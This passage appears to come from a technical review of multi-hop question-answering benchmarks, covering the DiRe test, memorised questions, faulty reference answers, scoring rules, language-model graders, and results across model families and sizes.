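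The weak-distractor questions could become multi-hop with different distractors, but the 26 with redundant information would stay single-hop even if the reader were given all of Wikipedia. Whether a question is multi-hop therefore depends partly on its distractors.

Comparison questions were harder to answer from one paragraph. Min and colleagues sorted them with automatic rules and found that 45% needed both paragraphs, such as "Who was born first, Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively?" The single-paragraph model scored 54.46 on these, which is near chance when there are two options. It scored 70.54 on the 17% that needed only one paragraph.

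People can also answer many of these questions with one of the gold paragraphs missing. Min and colleagues gave graduate students in natural language processing 200 bridge questions, each with only the gold paragraph containing the answer and eight distractors. The students reached an F1 of 82.06, against 87.37 for a different group who had all ten paragraphs. Many questions can even be answered without most of their words. When the researchers cut each question to five words, starting at the question word, the single-paragraph model still reached an F1 of 52.13.

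Min and colleagues then tried to repair the dataset with harder distractors. For each question, they took the 50 paragraphs that a keyword search ranked highest and kept the eight that the single-paragraph model rated most likely to contain the answer. The model's F1 fell from 67.08 to 46.84, and to 40.73 when the candidates also had to match the gold paragraphs in entity type. After training on distractors of the same kind, its F1 recovered to 60.10 and 58.42 respectively. Most of the fall therefore came from unfamiliar distractors, not from a new need to combine paragraphs. They suspect the harder distractors didn't create that need because the search matches words in the question and can't look for plausible distractors for the second hop.

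### The DiRe test

The single-paragraph models show that a system can score well without combining paragraphs, but not how much of an ordinary system's score comes from combining them. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues designed a test for this in *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* (2020). DiRe stands for "disconnected reasoning". The same four people later made MuSiQue.

Their example asks which country became independent in the year the Cold War began. One gold paragraph gives the year, 1947, and the other gives the year of India's independence. A model could pick India because it is the only country in the input with an independence date, and separately mark the only paragraph about the Cold War as support. It would get full credit for the answer and the evidence without comparing the years.

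The test works as follows for a question with two gold paragraphs:

1. Make two copies of the input, each with a different gold paragraph removed and all the distractors left in.
2. Let the model answer each copy separately and record its confidence.
3. Keep the more confident answer and compare it with the reference.

Neither copy contains both gold paragraphs, so the model can't have linked them. The test combines the supporting paragraphs the model chose from each copy. When a question has more than two gold paragraphs, the test splits them into two groups in every possible way (three ways for three paragraphs, seven for four) and counts the best result.

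Trivedi and colleagues estimate how much of a model's score could come from disconnected reasoning by taking the lower of its scores on the full input and the reduced copies for each question, then averaging. If a model has an F1 of 1 on the full input and 0.67 on the reduced copies, they attribute 0.67 to disconnected reasoning and 0.33 to linking facts. XLNet, a language model from 2019, had an answer F1 of 71.9 on HotpotQA, of which they attributed only 17.5 points to linking. The much simpler baseline model of Yang and colleagues had about as many. On a stricter measure that also requires the right supporting paragraphs, XLNet beat the baseline by 14 points, of which 3 came from linking.

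As a check, Trivedi and colleagues trained a version of XLNet that could read only one paragraph at a time. It scored nearly the same on the full and reduced inputs, as expected of a model that can't connect information across paragraphs.

Researchers can also use the test to measure a dataset, by training a strong model on the reduced copies so that it learns whatever shortcuts the data allows. XLNet trained this way reached an answer F1 of 59.8 on HotpotQA. Trivedi and colleagues then added copies with a gold paragraph missing, and a model got credit for a question only if it recognised that these copies were insufficient. The score available through disconnected reasoning fell to 40.7. The unanswerable questions in MuSiQue-Full come from the same idea.

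### The three benchmarks under the same tests

In the MuSiQue paper, Trivedi and colleagues ran these tests on all three benchmarks, with 20,000 training questions from each. The last row of the table gives support F1, which measures how well a model identifies the gold paragraphs. The other rows give answer F1.

| What the model gets | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue-Ans |
|---|---|---|---|
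| Question and one paragraph | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
| Question only | 19.6 | 27.0 | 4.6 |
| Paragraphs only | 18.4 | 50.1 | 3.4 |
| Reduced copies (DiRe) | 68.8 | 63.4 | 37.8 |
| Paragraphs only, support F1 | 67.6 | 92.0 | 0.0 |

Much of MuSiQue's advantage comes from removing pairs whose second hop doesn't depend on the first. Without that filter, the one-paragraph model would have scored 59.2 on MuSiQue, close to its scores on the other two benchmarks.

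Some of the gap arises because MuSiQue is harder for every model. The DiRe row comes from a system that selects a few paragraphs and then answers from them. With complete inputs, the same kind of system scored 79.5 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 47.3 on MuSiQue, so disconnected reasoning could recover about 80% of the normal score on each. MuSiQue's clearer advantage is that its lower DiRe score leaves more room for models to exceed it. A score of 80 is far above the DiRe score on MuSiQue but only 17 points above it on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

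The 92.0 score on 2WikiMultiHopQA means that a model could tell the gold paragraphs from the distractors almost perfectly without seeing the question. One likely cue is that the first gold paragraph of a bridge question has to name the subject of the second. The distractors come from a keyword search, so two of them are rarely linked this way, and matching their entity types to those of the gold paragraphs doesn't change that. The same model also got half the answer points without seeing the question.

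How well a model can identify the supporting paragraphs without seeing the question depends heavily on where the distractors come from. When Trivedi and colleagues rebuilt MuSiQue with distractors from all of Wikipedia, a model that was not given the question reached a support F1 of 66.4. With their usual distractors, which are gold paragraphs of other single-hop questions, it scored 0.0. A model trained on 2WikiMultiHopQA can therefore learn to ignore the distractors without judging whether they are relevant, and a small distractor gap for such a model is weak evidence of how it would handle misleading search results. A large language model that gets only a prompt has not had this training, unless the benchmark was in its training data.

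### When a shortcut pays

MuSiQue's makers justified their filters by arguing that a shortcut straight to the last hop can beat full reasoning on long questions. Whether it does depends heavily on how reliable a model is at each hop. The table gives the chance of completing every hop for three invented models:

| Success per hop | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64% | 51% | 41% |
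| 90% | 81% | 73% | 66% |
| 95% | 90% | 86% | 81% |

For the weakest of these models, a shortcut that is right 70% of the time is more accurate than full reasoning at every number of hops. For the middle model this is true only at four hops, and for the strongest it is never true. Shortcuts should therefore matter less as models get better at single hops, unless the shortcuts also become more accurate.

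The argument also implies that a model that reasons through every hop should lose accuracy with each added hop, while a model that skips to the last hop should not. Two models in the MuSiQue paper fit this pattern. One answers the sub-questions in order, and its F1 fell from 57.9 on two-hop questions to 47.9 on three-hop and 28.1 on four-hop questions. The other reads everything at once, and its F1 stayed around 42 for all three.

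*Hi-Q* (2026), a system that searches for paragraphs and splits a question into sub-questions when the first search is not enough, had F1 scores of 64.3, 55.2 and 39.2 on two-, three- and four-hop questions, with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the reader. If F1 is treated as a success rate, the two-hop score corresponds to about 80% per hop, which predicts 52 for three hops and 41 for four. Falling scores are weak evidence on their own that the questions need more than one paragraph, because longer questions are also harder to understand and to search for.

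### Large language models without the paragraphs

The models in these tests learned each benchmark's patterns from tens of thousands of examples. Today's large language models can instead draw on a memory of much of Wikipedia, so the question-only test measures how well they can answer from memory. *LastingBench* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports this test for nine models on the 200-question versions from *LongBench*, and *Hi-Q* reports it for two models on 1,000 questions per benchmark. The table gives exact match in percent. The last two rows come from *Hi-Q*, and the others are a selection from *LastingBench*.

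| Model, no paragraphs | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41 | 35 | 27 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39 | 33 | 17 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 37 | 30 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 27 | 28 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 24 | 9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 29.4 | 23.1 | 13.1 |
| GPT-5 | not given | not given | 25.0 |

GPT-5's answer F1 on MuSiQue was 37.6 without any paragraphs, about the same as the DiRe score of 37.8. The 2021 model that was trained on the benchmark and given all 20 paragraphs at once scored 42.3, which is not much higher. MuSiQue's filters removed first-hop questions that a 2021 model could answer from memory, but not those that only later models could. The newest model in the table is from 2025, and current models probably score higher.

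The scores in the 2WikiMultiHopQA column need to be corrected for guessing. Comparison and bridge-comparison questions make up 51% of that dataset, and they offer a choice between two names or between yes and no. A model that guessed at random on those questions and got all the others wrong would score about 25. The lowest scores in the column are no higher than that, so they aren't evidence that the models have memorized anything.

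Closed-book scores also depend on whether the model may decline to answer. This may help explain why Fang and colleagues measured 9% on MuSiQue for Qwen2.5-7B, while the similarly sized models that Zhang and colleagues tested, most of which replied "Unanswerable", stayed below 2%. *From Crawled to Published* (2025) reports a larger gap on the copy of HotpotQA in the KILT benchmark collection. The model that writes the final answers had an accuracy of 0.67 without documents when it had to give its best guess, compared with 0.86 for the full search system. Another closed-book score on the same questions was 0.00, apparently from a prompt that let the model decline. A closed-book score near zero may therefore only mean that the model tends to decline when unsure.

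*GRASP* adjusts for memory by asking the model each question several times without documents and weighting the question by −log₂ of the share of correct answers. The weight is 0 if the model is always right, 1 if it is right half the time, and 3 if it is right once in eight attempts. Based on the published totals for Google's Gemini 3 Flash in the search setting, correctly answered questions have an average weight of about 1.4 on HotpotQA, 1.6 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 2.5 on MuSiQue. A correct answer on MuSiQue is therefore better evidence that the system used what it found.

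### Tests for memorised questions

A model that answers correctly without the paragraphs may have seen the question during training, or it may know the separate facts and combine them. A closed-book test can't distinguish these two cases. For example, someone who knows that Versace founded Versus, and how he died, can say how the founder of Versus died without having seen the question.

*SynthWorlds* (2025) measures the combined effect of both kinds of memory with two matching sets of documents and questions, one about real entities and one about invented ones. Closed-book scores on its multi-hop questions were about 20 for real entities and near zero for invented ones. When the models could search the documents and reason between searches, this gap shrank by 5.2 points for GPT-5-mini and by 10.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, leaving roughly half of it or more. Knowledge from training therefore still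 helped when the models could look up the text they needed.

Fang and colleagues tried to detect memorised questions more directly. In one test, they used GPT-4o to reword HotpotQA questions so that the original answer should no longer be right, then counted how often models still gave it. Claude 3 Haiku did so for 40% of the questions, GPT-4o for 18% and DeepSeek-V3 for 13%. Fang and colleagues attribute this to memory, but a model that had not memorised the questions could make the same mistake by reading carelessly, since the paragraphs were unchanged and still contained the original answer.

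In another test they rephrased the questions without changing the meaning. Qwen3-8B's exact match on 2WikiMultiHopQA fell from 83% to 50% and Qwen3-32B's from 83% to 58%. These drops are far larger than chance variation on 200 questions would explain. But Phi-4 rose from 63% to 80% and Claude 3 Haiku from 60% to 70%. Across the nine models, exact match fell by an average of about 3 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 5 on HotpotQA. The two Qwen3 results are suspicious, but the test doesn't support a general claim that models have memorised the wording.

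Finally, they rewrote the evidence to contradict what models know, and most models' scores fell, by as much as 30% for DeepSeek-V3 on HotpotQA. In a control with randomly chosen new answers, scores were between those on the original and contradicting versions. This result is consistent with models relying on memory, although text chosen for being surprising may also be harder to read.

Fang and colleagues rewrote 81% of the questions in 2WikiMultiHopQA, 71% in HotpotQA and 61% in MuSiQue because their procedure had flagged them as leaked. The procedure flags a question if the model answers it without paragraphs, keeps the old answer to the reworded question, or fails a rephrased version of it. A question that is too hard for the model meets the last condition, so these shares are not rates of memorisation.

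### Having a shortcut and using it

Evidence that a shortcut exists doesn't prove that a given model uses it. The single-paragraph BERT model answers many HotpotQA questions without linking information across paragraphs, but another model may reach the same answers by working through both hops. Similarly, the fact that students did well with one gold paragraph missing doesn't show how the students given all ten paragraphs used them.

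The DiRe test comes closer because it uses the same model on both the full and the reduced input, but it still measures what the model does when a paragraph is missing. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that a model may behave differently with partial input, and a model that normally links the facts may guess when one is missing. The 54.4 points they attribute to disconnected reasoning in XLNet are therefore better read as an upper limit on the points it earned that way.

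They also concede that the test is unfair to a model that has already learned one of the facts. If it has memorized that the Cold War began in 1947, it needs only the paragraph with the date of India's independence to compare the two. It has made both hops, but the test counts the answer as disconnected. This problem was minor for XLNet but is serious for current models. According to *Hi-Q*, GPT-5 often filled in bridge entities that the search had never returned. Such a model may still make both hops when a gold paragraph is removed from its input.

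Requiring a system to cite evidence for each answer is one way to test whether it uses the documents. *Hi-Q* has a variant that must cite a gold document for every answer, including the intermediate ones. On 634 MuSiQue questions with reliable labels, this variant scored 47.6 on exact match, against 47.5 for the normal version, with GPT-4o-mini as the reader in both. The variant should have scored lower if many of the normal version's correct answers had come from memory with no supporting document. The test would not detect a model that remembers an answer and then finds a document to cite for it.

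## Human scores, wrong labels and the effect of the scoring rule

A reader who understood every paragraph would still score below 100 on these benchmarks, because some reference answers are wrong and the scoring rules reject some correct answers. Human scores give a rough idea of the highest achievable score, but they depend heavily on how researchers measure them.

### How well people score

Yang and colleagues had at least three more crowd workers answer each of 1,000 HotpotQA development and test questions. They treated the question writer's answer as the prediction and scored it against the new answer it matched best, which gave an answer F1 of 91.40. The workers agreed less on which sentences supported the answer, so joint EM was 52.30. For an upper bound, they scored each worker's answer against everyone else's and kept the best result for each question, which gave an answer F1 of 98.77.

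For 2WikiMultiHopQA, Ho and colleagues had three graduate students answer each of 100 test questions. Their average F1 was 82.34, or 91.79 when only the best of the three answers to each question counted.

Trivedi and colleagues then tested all three benchmarks in the same way. They drew 125 questions from each, shuffled them together and collected three answers per question. Fifteen crowd workers tried out, and the seven who scored above 75 on all three datasets answered the questions. The human score is the F1 of the most common of the three answers against the dataset's reference, with ties broken at random. The upper bound uses the highest-scoring of the three.

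| Answer F1 | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue-Ans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset makers' own test | 91.4 | 82.3 | 78.0 |
| Its upper bound | 98.8 | 91.8 | 88.6 |
| Same workers, 125 questions each | 84.5 | 83.2 | 78.0 |
| Its upper bound | 91.8 | 89.0 | 88.6 |

The two HotpotQA scores differ by 7 points, probably because they measure different things. In the original test, the person making the prediction had written the question from the two gold paragraphs and only had to match one of several new answers. In the later test, newcomers had to find the answer among ten paragraphs and match a single reference. For example, if the question writer answered "UK" and three later workers answered "UK", "Britain" and "United Kingdom", the original method gives full marks because one new answer matches. The later method picks one of the three tied answers at random as the reference, so it gives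 0 two times out of three.

The upper bounds differ for a similar reason. In the original test, two workers who gave the same answer earned full marks even if it differed from the dataset's reference answer. The score of 98.77 therefore measures how often workers agreed with each other, and 91.8 is a better guide to what a reader can score against the labels.

Some of the differences between the human scores may also be due to chance. With 125 questions, the standard error of a score near 85 is about 3 points. The gap between HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA is well below that, and even MuSiQue's lower human score could be partly due to chance.

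A model can beat the human score without reading better than people do. After training on all of 2WikiMultiHopQA, Longformer scored 87.7, above the workers' 83.2. Training on a benchmark teaches a model how the reference answers are usually worded, which the workers had little chance to learn. The upper bounds of 89 to 92 are a reasonable guess at the highest score a reader without that training could reach. Keeping the best of three wordings raises these bounds, while any questions that all three workers misread lower them.

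### Wrong and ambiguous reference answers

Ho and colleagues checked 100 training questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA and found eight in which the Wikipedia text did not match the Wikidata fact. For example, Wikidata lists Hrant Dink as the husband of Rakel Dink, but the sentence that the program took as evidence mentions him only in the name of the Hrant Dink Foundation, which she heads. The reference answer to such a question may still be true, so a model that remembers the fact can get it right even though a reader who relies on the paragraphs can't.

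HotpotQA also has unanswerable questions. Yang and colleagues classified 100 questions by hand and found 2 that were unanswerable, and a second sample of 100, from the harder training questions, also had 2. A count of 2 in 100 is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from under 1% to about 7%. They also found single-hop questions, but these don't lower the highest possible score, since they can still have correct answers.

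Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) found many more problems in a later check, *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* They gave 250 HotpotQA questions to a range of leading models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They removed 66 questions (26%) as badly written or ambiguous and corrected the answers to 6 others. On the remaining 184, four of the 24 model versions they tested made no errors, and the worst made ten. They attribute 91% of the models' errors on the original questions to faults in the benchmark, not counting harmless differences such as "five" for "5", which a language model had already resolved.

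According to Vendrow and colleagues, most of the problems in their reading-comprehension sets came from open-ended questions, for which nobody can list every acceptable answer, so the 26% is not a rate of wrong labels. The near-perfect scores on the cleaned set are also somewhat inflated, because an ambiguous question stayed in the set if every model happened to give the reference answer and was removed otherwise.

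Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, also found a high rate of wrong reference answers. They sampled 50 questions from each of four datasets, including HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, and discarded 39 of the 200 because the reference answer was incorrect. They don't break this down by dataset. The sample doesn't look random, because one of their models, Llama 3.1 70B, had no exact matches on the remaining 161 questions, although it scored 61% on one of the four full datasets. If the sample consists mostly of questions that this model failed on exact match, wrong labels are overrepresented and 39 in 200 overestimates their rate in the full datasets.

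There is less evidence on MuSiQue's labels. For MuSiQue-Full, one of the dataset's makers judged whether 50 questions could be answered from their paragraphs and agreed with the label on 45. The other five could be mistakes in the labels or in that person's judgments. *REALHOP* (2026) rebuilds 790 MuSiQue questions with invented names as answers, and its annotators accepted 98 of 100 sampled items. In the two they rejected, a pronoun referred to the wrong person or thing. This shows that most of the rebuilt chains of evidence are coherent, but it doesn't test the original answers.

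### Correct answers that string matching rejects

Gao and colleagues first scored answers by containment, which counts a reply as right if the reference answer appears anywhere in it. This rule is more lenient than exact match, but 36 of 200 HotpotQA replies (18%) were correct and failed it. The table shows how three of their example pairs score under each rule.

| Equivalent answers | Exact match | Containment | Answer F1 |
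|---|---|---|---|
| "3" and "three" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Bill Clinton" and "William Jefferson Clinton" | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| "1986-2013" and "from 1986 to 2013" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The dates get no credit even on F1 because the standard cleaning step deletes the hyphen without leaving a space, which turns "1986-2013" into the single word "19862013". Containment can also give credit to a wrong reply to a yes/no question, because the reference "no" appears inside "know" and "another".

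Long replies are a larger problem for exact match and F1. If a reply contains all *r* words of the reference plus *e* extra words, its recall is 1, its precision is *r* ÷ (*r* + *e*), and the formula for F1 reduces to:

F1 = 2*r* ÷ (2*r* + *e*)

One 2WikiMultiHopQA question asks why a film's director died, and the reference is "stroke". A model replied "Anselmo Duarte died due to complications from a stroke". After cleaning, the reply has one matching word and seven extra ones, so F1 is 2 ÷ 9, or 0.22, and EM is 0. A wrong reply can get a higher F1. For example, "30 May" scores 0.5 when the reference is "30 April".

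Each extra word lowers the score more when the reference is short (small *r*). Zhang and colleagues, who scored MuSiQue by exact match, estimate that F1 or containment would have raised their scores by roughly 8 to 15 points. For a model with an exact match of 28%, that would be a relative increase of about 30% to 50% from the choice of scoring rule alone.

The scoring rule can change which model scores higher. Ho, Huang and colleagues gave eight models about 1,100 HotpotQA questions, excluding yes/no questions, and asked them to reason step by step. They then had another model, Qwen 2.5 72B, grade every reply that failed exact match. The table shows results for five of the eight models.

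| Model | Exact match | Answer F1 | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 14.8 | 32.2 | 75.5 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 7.1 | 26.1 | 84.6 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 41.2 | 56.9 | 82.4 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 38.4 | 55.0 | 91.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.4 | 72.9 | 88.7 |

The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scores higher than the 72-billion-parameter one on exact match and F1, but the larger model is 9 points ahead on the grader's scores. Mixtral has the lowest exact match in the table, but the grader accepted 85% of its replies.

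### Language models as graders

In model-graded scoring, a language model gets the question, the reference answer and the reply, and decides whether the reply is correct. Some researchers also include the gold paragraph. Gao and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini this way and checked 100 of its decisions by hand on each of four datasets, including HotpotQA. It had rejected 17 correct replies, or 4.25% of the 400 decisions. The rate among correct replies alone must be higher, since some of the 400 replies were wrong. Gao and colleagues don't report how many wrong replies it accepted.

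Ho, Huang and colleagues compared graders with human judgements on 1,288 replies. The correlation was 0.85 for Qwen 2.5 72B, 0.75 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.65 for Mistral 7B, against 0.40 for F1 and 0.22 for exact match. F1 and exact match probably look worse here than they would on a whole benchmark, because the sample seems to contain few exact matches. The ranking of the graders should be more reliable. Leaving the paragraphs out of the grader's prompt raised Qwen's correlation to 0.91.

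Qwen's correlation with human judgments was lowest for job titles, at only 0.35. One question asked which profession two people shared, and the reference answer was "actor". A model listed five professions, including actor, which the human annotator marked wrong but the grader marked right. Such leniency rewards models that list several possibilities, though jobs made up only about 8% of the HotpotQA questions in the study.

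A grader might also favour its own answers. Ho, Huang and colleagues looked for cases in which a model accepted its own answer and all six other graders rejected it. This happened for 5.8% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers that failed exact match, and for under 1% with the other three models tested.

Some more recent checks report percentage agreement together with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

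kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If a grader and a person each mark 80% of replies as correct, they will agree on 68% by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they actually agree on 93%, kappa is 0.78.

In *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?* (2026), two annotators checked 500 MuSiQue replies. The paper's grader judged each step of the reasoning as well as the answer. It agreed with people on 96% of decisions about whether the answer followed from the reasoning, and on 90% about whether the reply cited the right documents. *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions whose answers are lists, reports 92.8% agreement between its grader and people, with a kappa of 0.79, on replies from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and a Qwen 3.5 model. The grader was slightly stricter.

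These rates may not hold for another grader or dataset. *Long-Context Reasoning Through Proxy-Based Chain-of-Thought Tuning* grades HotpotQA replies with GPT-5-mini and cites 98% agreement with people, but that figure comes from the earlier work that supplied its prompt. Even a good grader will reject a right answer if the reference is wrong.

### Which comparisons the scoring rule spoils

A model trained on the benchmark has learned to reply in a few words copied from the text, while a general-purpose model with only a prompt may reply in full sentences, so comparing the two by exact match or F1 partly measures style. Comparing people with general-purpose models has the same problem, since the workers in the test by Trivedi and colleagues answered by highlighting words in the paragraphs. Comparisons between model sizes, as with the two Qwen models, are unreliable unless the replies are similar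 in length. Researchers can reduce the problem by asking every model for a short final answer and scoring only that.

The distractor gap compares a model with itself, but it isn't immune. Let *a* be the true share of correct replies, *m* the share of correct replies that the rule rejects and *w* the share of wrong replies that it accepts. Then:

measured score = *a*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *a*)*w*

If *m* and *w* are the same with and without distractors, the measured gap is the true gap times (1 − *m* − *w*). A rule that rejects a quarter of correct replies and accepts no wrong ones would reduce a true gap of 10 points to 7.5. The relative drop would stay the same in that case, which is a reason to report it alongside the gap in points.

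Exact match rejected about 92% of the Mixtral replies that the grader accepted, which would shrink a true gap of 10 points to less than 1. For Gemma 2 9B it rejected 36%, which would shrink the same gap to about 6. On exact match, Mixtral would therefore look much better at ignoring distractors even if the true gaps were equal.

The calculation also assumes that a model replies in the same style in both conditions, but its style can change with the input. When Zhang and colleagues told Llama-3.1-8B to rely on the wrong documents, its average reply grew from about 331 to 1,052 characters. If distractors also make a model give longer replies, exact match will mark some replies wrong for their extra words even though they contain the answer.

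## Scores across model families and sizes

Studies of these benchmarks rarely use the same prompt, question sample and scoring rule, and changing any of these can affect a score more than using a larger model would. The most reliable comparisons therefore come from single studies that tested several models with the same procedure. Even these can't isolate the effect of size, because models of different sizes also differ in training. Scores below are answer F1 out of 100 unless otherwise noted.

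### From the 2018 baseline to Claude Sonnet 4.6

The 2018 baseline of Yang and colleagues scored 58.99 on HotpotQA in the distractor setting and 34.40 with open retrieval. Transformer models soon scored higher. In 2021 Trivedi and colleagues reported 78.4 on HotpotQA and 87.7 on 2WikiMultiHopQA for Longformer, trained on the full training data of each.

Their best validation score on MuSiQue was only 49.8, from the system that answers the sub-questions in order. MuSiQue's smaller training set doesn't explain the low score, because models trained on 20,000 questions from each benchmark showed a similar gap.

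Nobody seems to have published scores in the original distractor setting for the strongest models of late 2026. The newest final-answer scores for a closed model on all three benchmarks appear to come from *Track, Rank, Crack* (Liu, 2026), which tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the full validation sets. Sonnet had 20 turns in which it could search the question's own 10 or 20 paragraphs and see the three best matches, open a paragraph by its title, or give a final answer. It therefore had to deal with fewer distractors at a time than if it had read all the paragraphs at once, but a poor query could miss a gold paragraph.

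Liu compared several prompting methods. In ReAct, a standard method, the model alternates between writing a thought and using a tool. Liu's own method, SLEUTH, makes the model keep a written list of confirmed facts, candidate answers and open questions. Liu also instructs the model to answer at turn 14 if it has at least two facts, and to copy the wording of its answer from the source.

| Year | System | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
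|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Baseline | 59.0 | – | – |
| 2019 | BERT, one paragraph at a time | 67.1 | – | – |
| 2020 | XLNet | 71.9 | – | – |
| 2021 | Longformer, full training data | 78.4 | 87.7 | – |
| 2021 | Best MuSiQue system | – | – | 49.8 |
| 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 with ReAct | 76.9 | 82.9 | 65.4 |
| 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 with SLEUTH | 80.6 | 84.5 | 73.3 |

Sonnet's MuSiQue scores in this table are averages over two-, three- and four-hop questions, weighted by the number of questions of each length.

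Nearly all the progress since 2021 has been on MuSiQue, where the best score rose by 23.5 points. The best score rose by about 2 points on HotpotQA and fell by 3 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Scores on those two benchmarks were already close to those of crowd workers (84.5 and 83.2, respectively), which left little room to improve. Longformer was also trained on the benchmarks, while Sonnet was only prompted.

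Liu ran the same tests on GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. This table gives exact match.

| Model and method | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, ReAct | 60.2 | 73.1 | 51.7 |
| GLM-5, ReAct | 64.6 | 69.6 | 50.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, SLEUTH | 66.1 | 76.4 | 63.4 |
| GLM-5, SLEUTH | 65.6 | 72.3 | 57.1 |

GLM-5 leads on HotpotQA by 4.4 points with ReAct but trails by half a point with SLEUTH, so the ranking of the two models depends on the method. Some of SLEUTH's advantage comes from shorter answers. On two-hop MuSiQue questions, 13.3% of Sonnet's replies with ReAct contained the reference answer plus extra words, against 8.1% with SLEUTH. This difference accounts for about 5 of the 12 points that SLEUTH added on those questions. Liu tuned the 14-turn rule on these benchmarks, which may have slightly inflated SLEUTH's scores.

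### Size and generation among open models

In *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, Li, Shi and Li (2026) tested open models on the first 2,000 validation questions of HotpotQA and MuSiQue. Each model received all the paragraphs, wrote out its reasoning, and then gave a short answer. Four of the models are versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network, a common measure of size). Qwen3.5-4B is a newer model from the same family, and Gemma4-E4B is a small model from Google. The table gives only exact match for these two.

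| Model | HotpotQA F1 | HotpotQA EM | MuSiQue F1 | MuSiQue EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 66.1 | 48.0 | 43.4 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 68.0 | 50.9 | 48.3 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 69.6 | 53.2 | 49.3 | 35.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 70.7 | 53.2 | 53.3 | 38.6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | – | 61.8 | – | 38.5 |
| Gemma4-E4B | – | 58.6 | – | 37.2 |

Within Qwen3, F1 rises slowly with each increase in model size. An eightfold increase in parameters adds 4.6 points on HotpotQA (about 1.5 per doubling) and 9.9 on MuSiQue (about 3.3 per doubling). With 2,000 questions, the standard error of an exact-match score near 50% is about 1.1 points, so the differences of 1 to 2 points between neighbouring sizes on HotpotQA are weak evidence on their own, though all of them are increases.

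Some of the rise in F1 on HotpotQA seems to come from wording, as the larger models may have added fewer unnecessary words. When Li and colleagues accepted any reply that contained the reference answer, the four sizes scored 64.5, 63.7, 65.9 and 66.5, a rise of only 2 points. On MuSiQue, scores under the same rule rose from 39.0 to 47.7, nearly as much as F1 did, so the benefit of size is clearer there.

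The MuSiQue scores are not quite comparable with scores on the full validation set. Li and colleagues used the first 2,000 questions, which include only 174 of the 405 four-hop ones, and this raises the scores. They also cut each input at 12,000 characters, which lowers the scores because it removed at least one gold paragraph from 171 questions. Without those 171 questions, the exact match of the Qwen3 models is 1.6 to 2.0 points higher and their order is the same.

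A newer model generation brought a larger gain on HotpotQA than an eightfold increase in size. Qwen3.5-4B beat Qwen3-32B there by 8.6 points of exact match, and tied with it on MuSiQue. However, the Qwen3 models had at most 512 tokens for reasoning, while the two newer models had 4,096 and gave their answers in a separate request. Reasoning length can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3.5-4B still led on HotpotQA by 54.3 to 47.4 when both models had to answer without their reasoning.

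OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b was similarly accurate. Judging by the number of questions it failed, its exact-match score was about 54 to 56 on HotpotQA and 37 to 38 on MuSiQue.

In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5 models with 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters on single-hop questions, then had each model answer the sub-questions of two-hop MuSiQue questions in order. The resulting answers, which the researchers used as training labels, were correct 45% of the time for the smallest model and 65% for the largest.

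Larger models also scored higher on HotpotQA in the model-graded results of Ho, Huang and colleagues, by about 9 points in both the Qwen 2 and Mistral families.

Differences between studies can be larger than any of these effects. In *To Isolate or to Score?* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B, an older model, had an F1 of 21.3 on 100 MuSiQue questions with all 20 paragraphs, less than half the score of Qwen3-8B in the table above. The same model reached 39.6 in a setup with three cooperating agents. That 18-point gain is almost twice the difference between Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B. The sample is small, however, and the 95% interval for the corresponding gain in exact match runs from 5 to 27 points.

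### Reasoning before the answer

Li and colleagues also measured how much the written reasoning contributes. They replaced it with a short placeholder and had the model answer from the question and the same paragraphs.

| Model | HotpotQA, with reasoning | HotpotQA, without | MuSiQue, with reasoning | MuSiQue, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 66.1 | 55.8 | 43.4 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 68.0 | 60.7 | 48.3 | 35.3 |
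| Qwen3-14B | 69.6 | 59.0 | 49.3 | 38.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 70.7 | 63.3 | 53.3 | 43.0 |

Reasoning adds 7 to 11 points on HotpotQA and 10 to 14 on MuSiQue. The smallest model with reasoning scores higher than the largest without it on HotpotQA and matches it on MuSiQue. Without reasoning, HotpotQA scores don't rise steadily with model size, and the 14-billion-parameter model scores lower than the 8-billion-parameter one.

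A model may answer worse when a placeholder replaces its reasoning than when its prompt asks for a direct answer, so the benefit of reasoning may be smaller than it looks. The benefit may be understated for Qwen3-32B, which wrote no reasoning for 38.9% of the MuSiQue questions and so probably got a lower "with reasoning" score.

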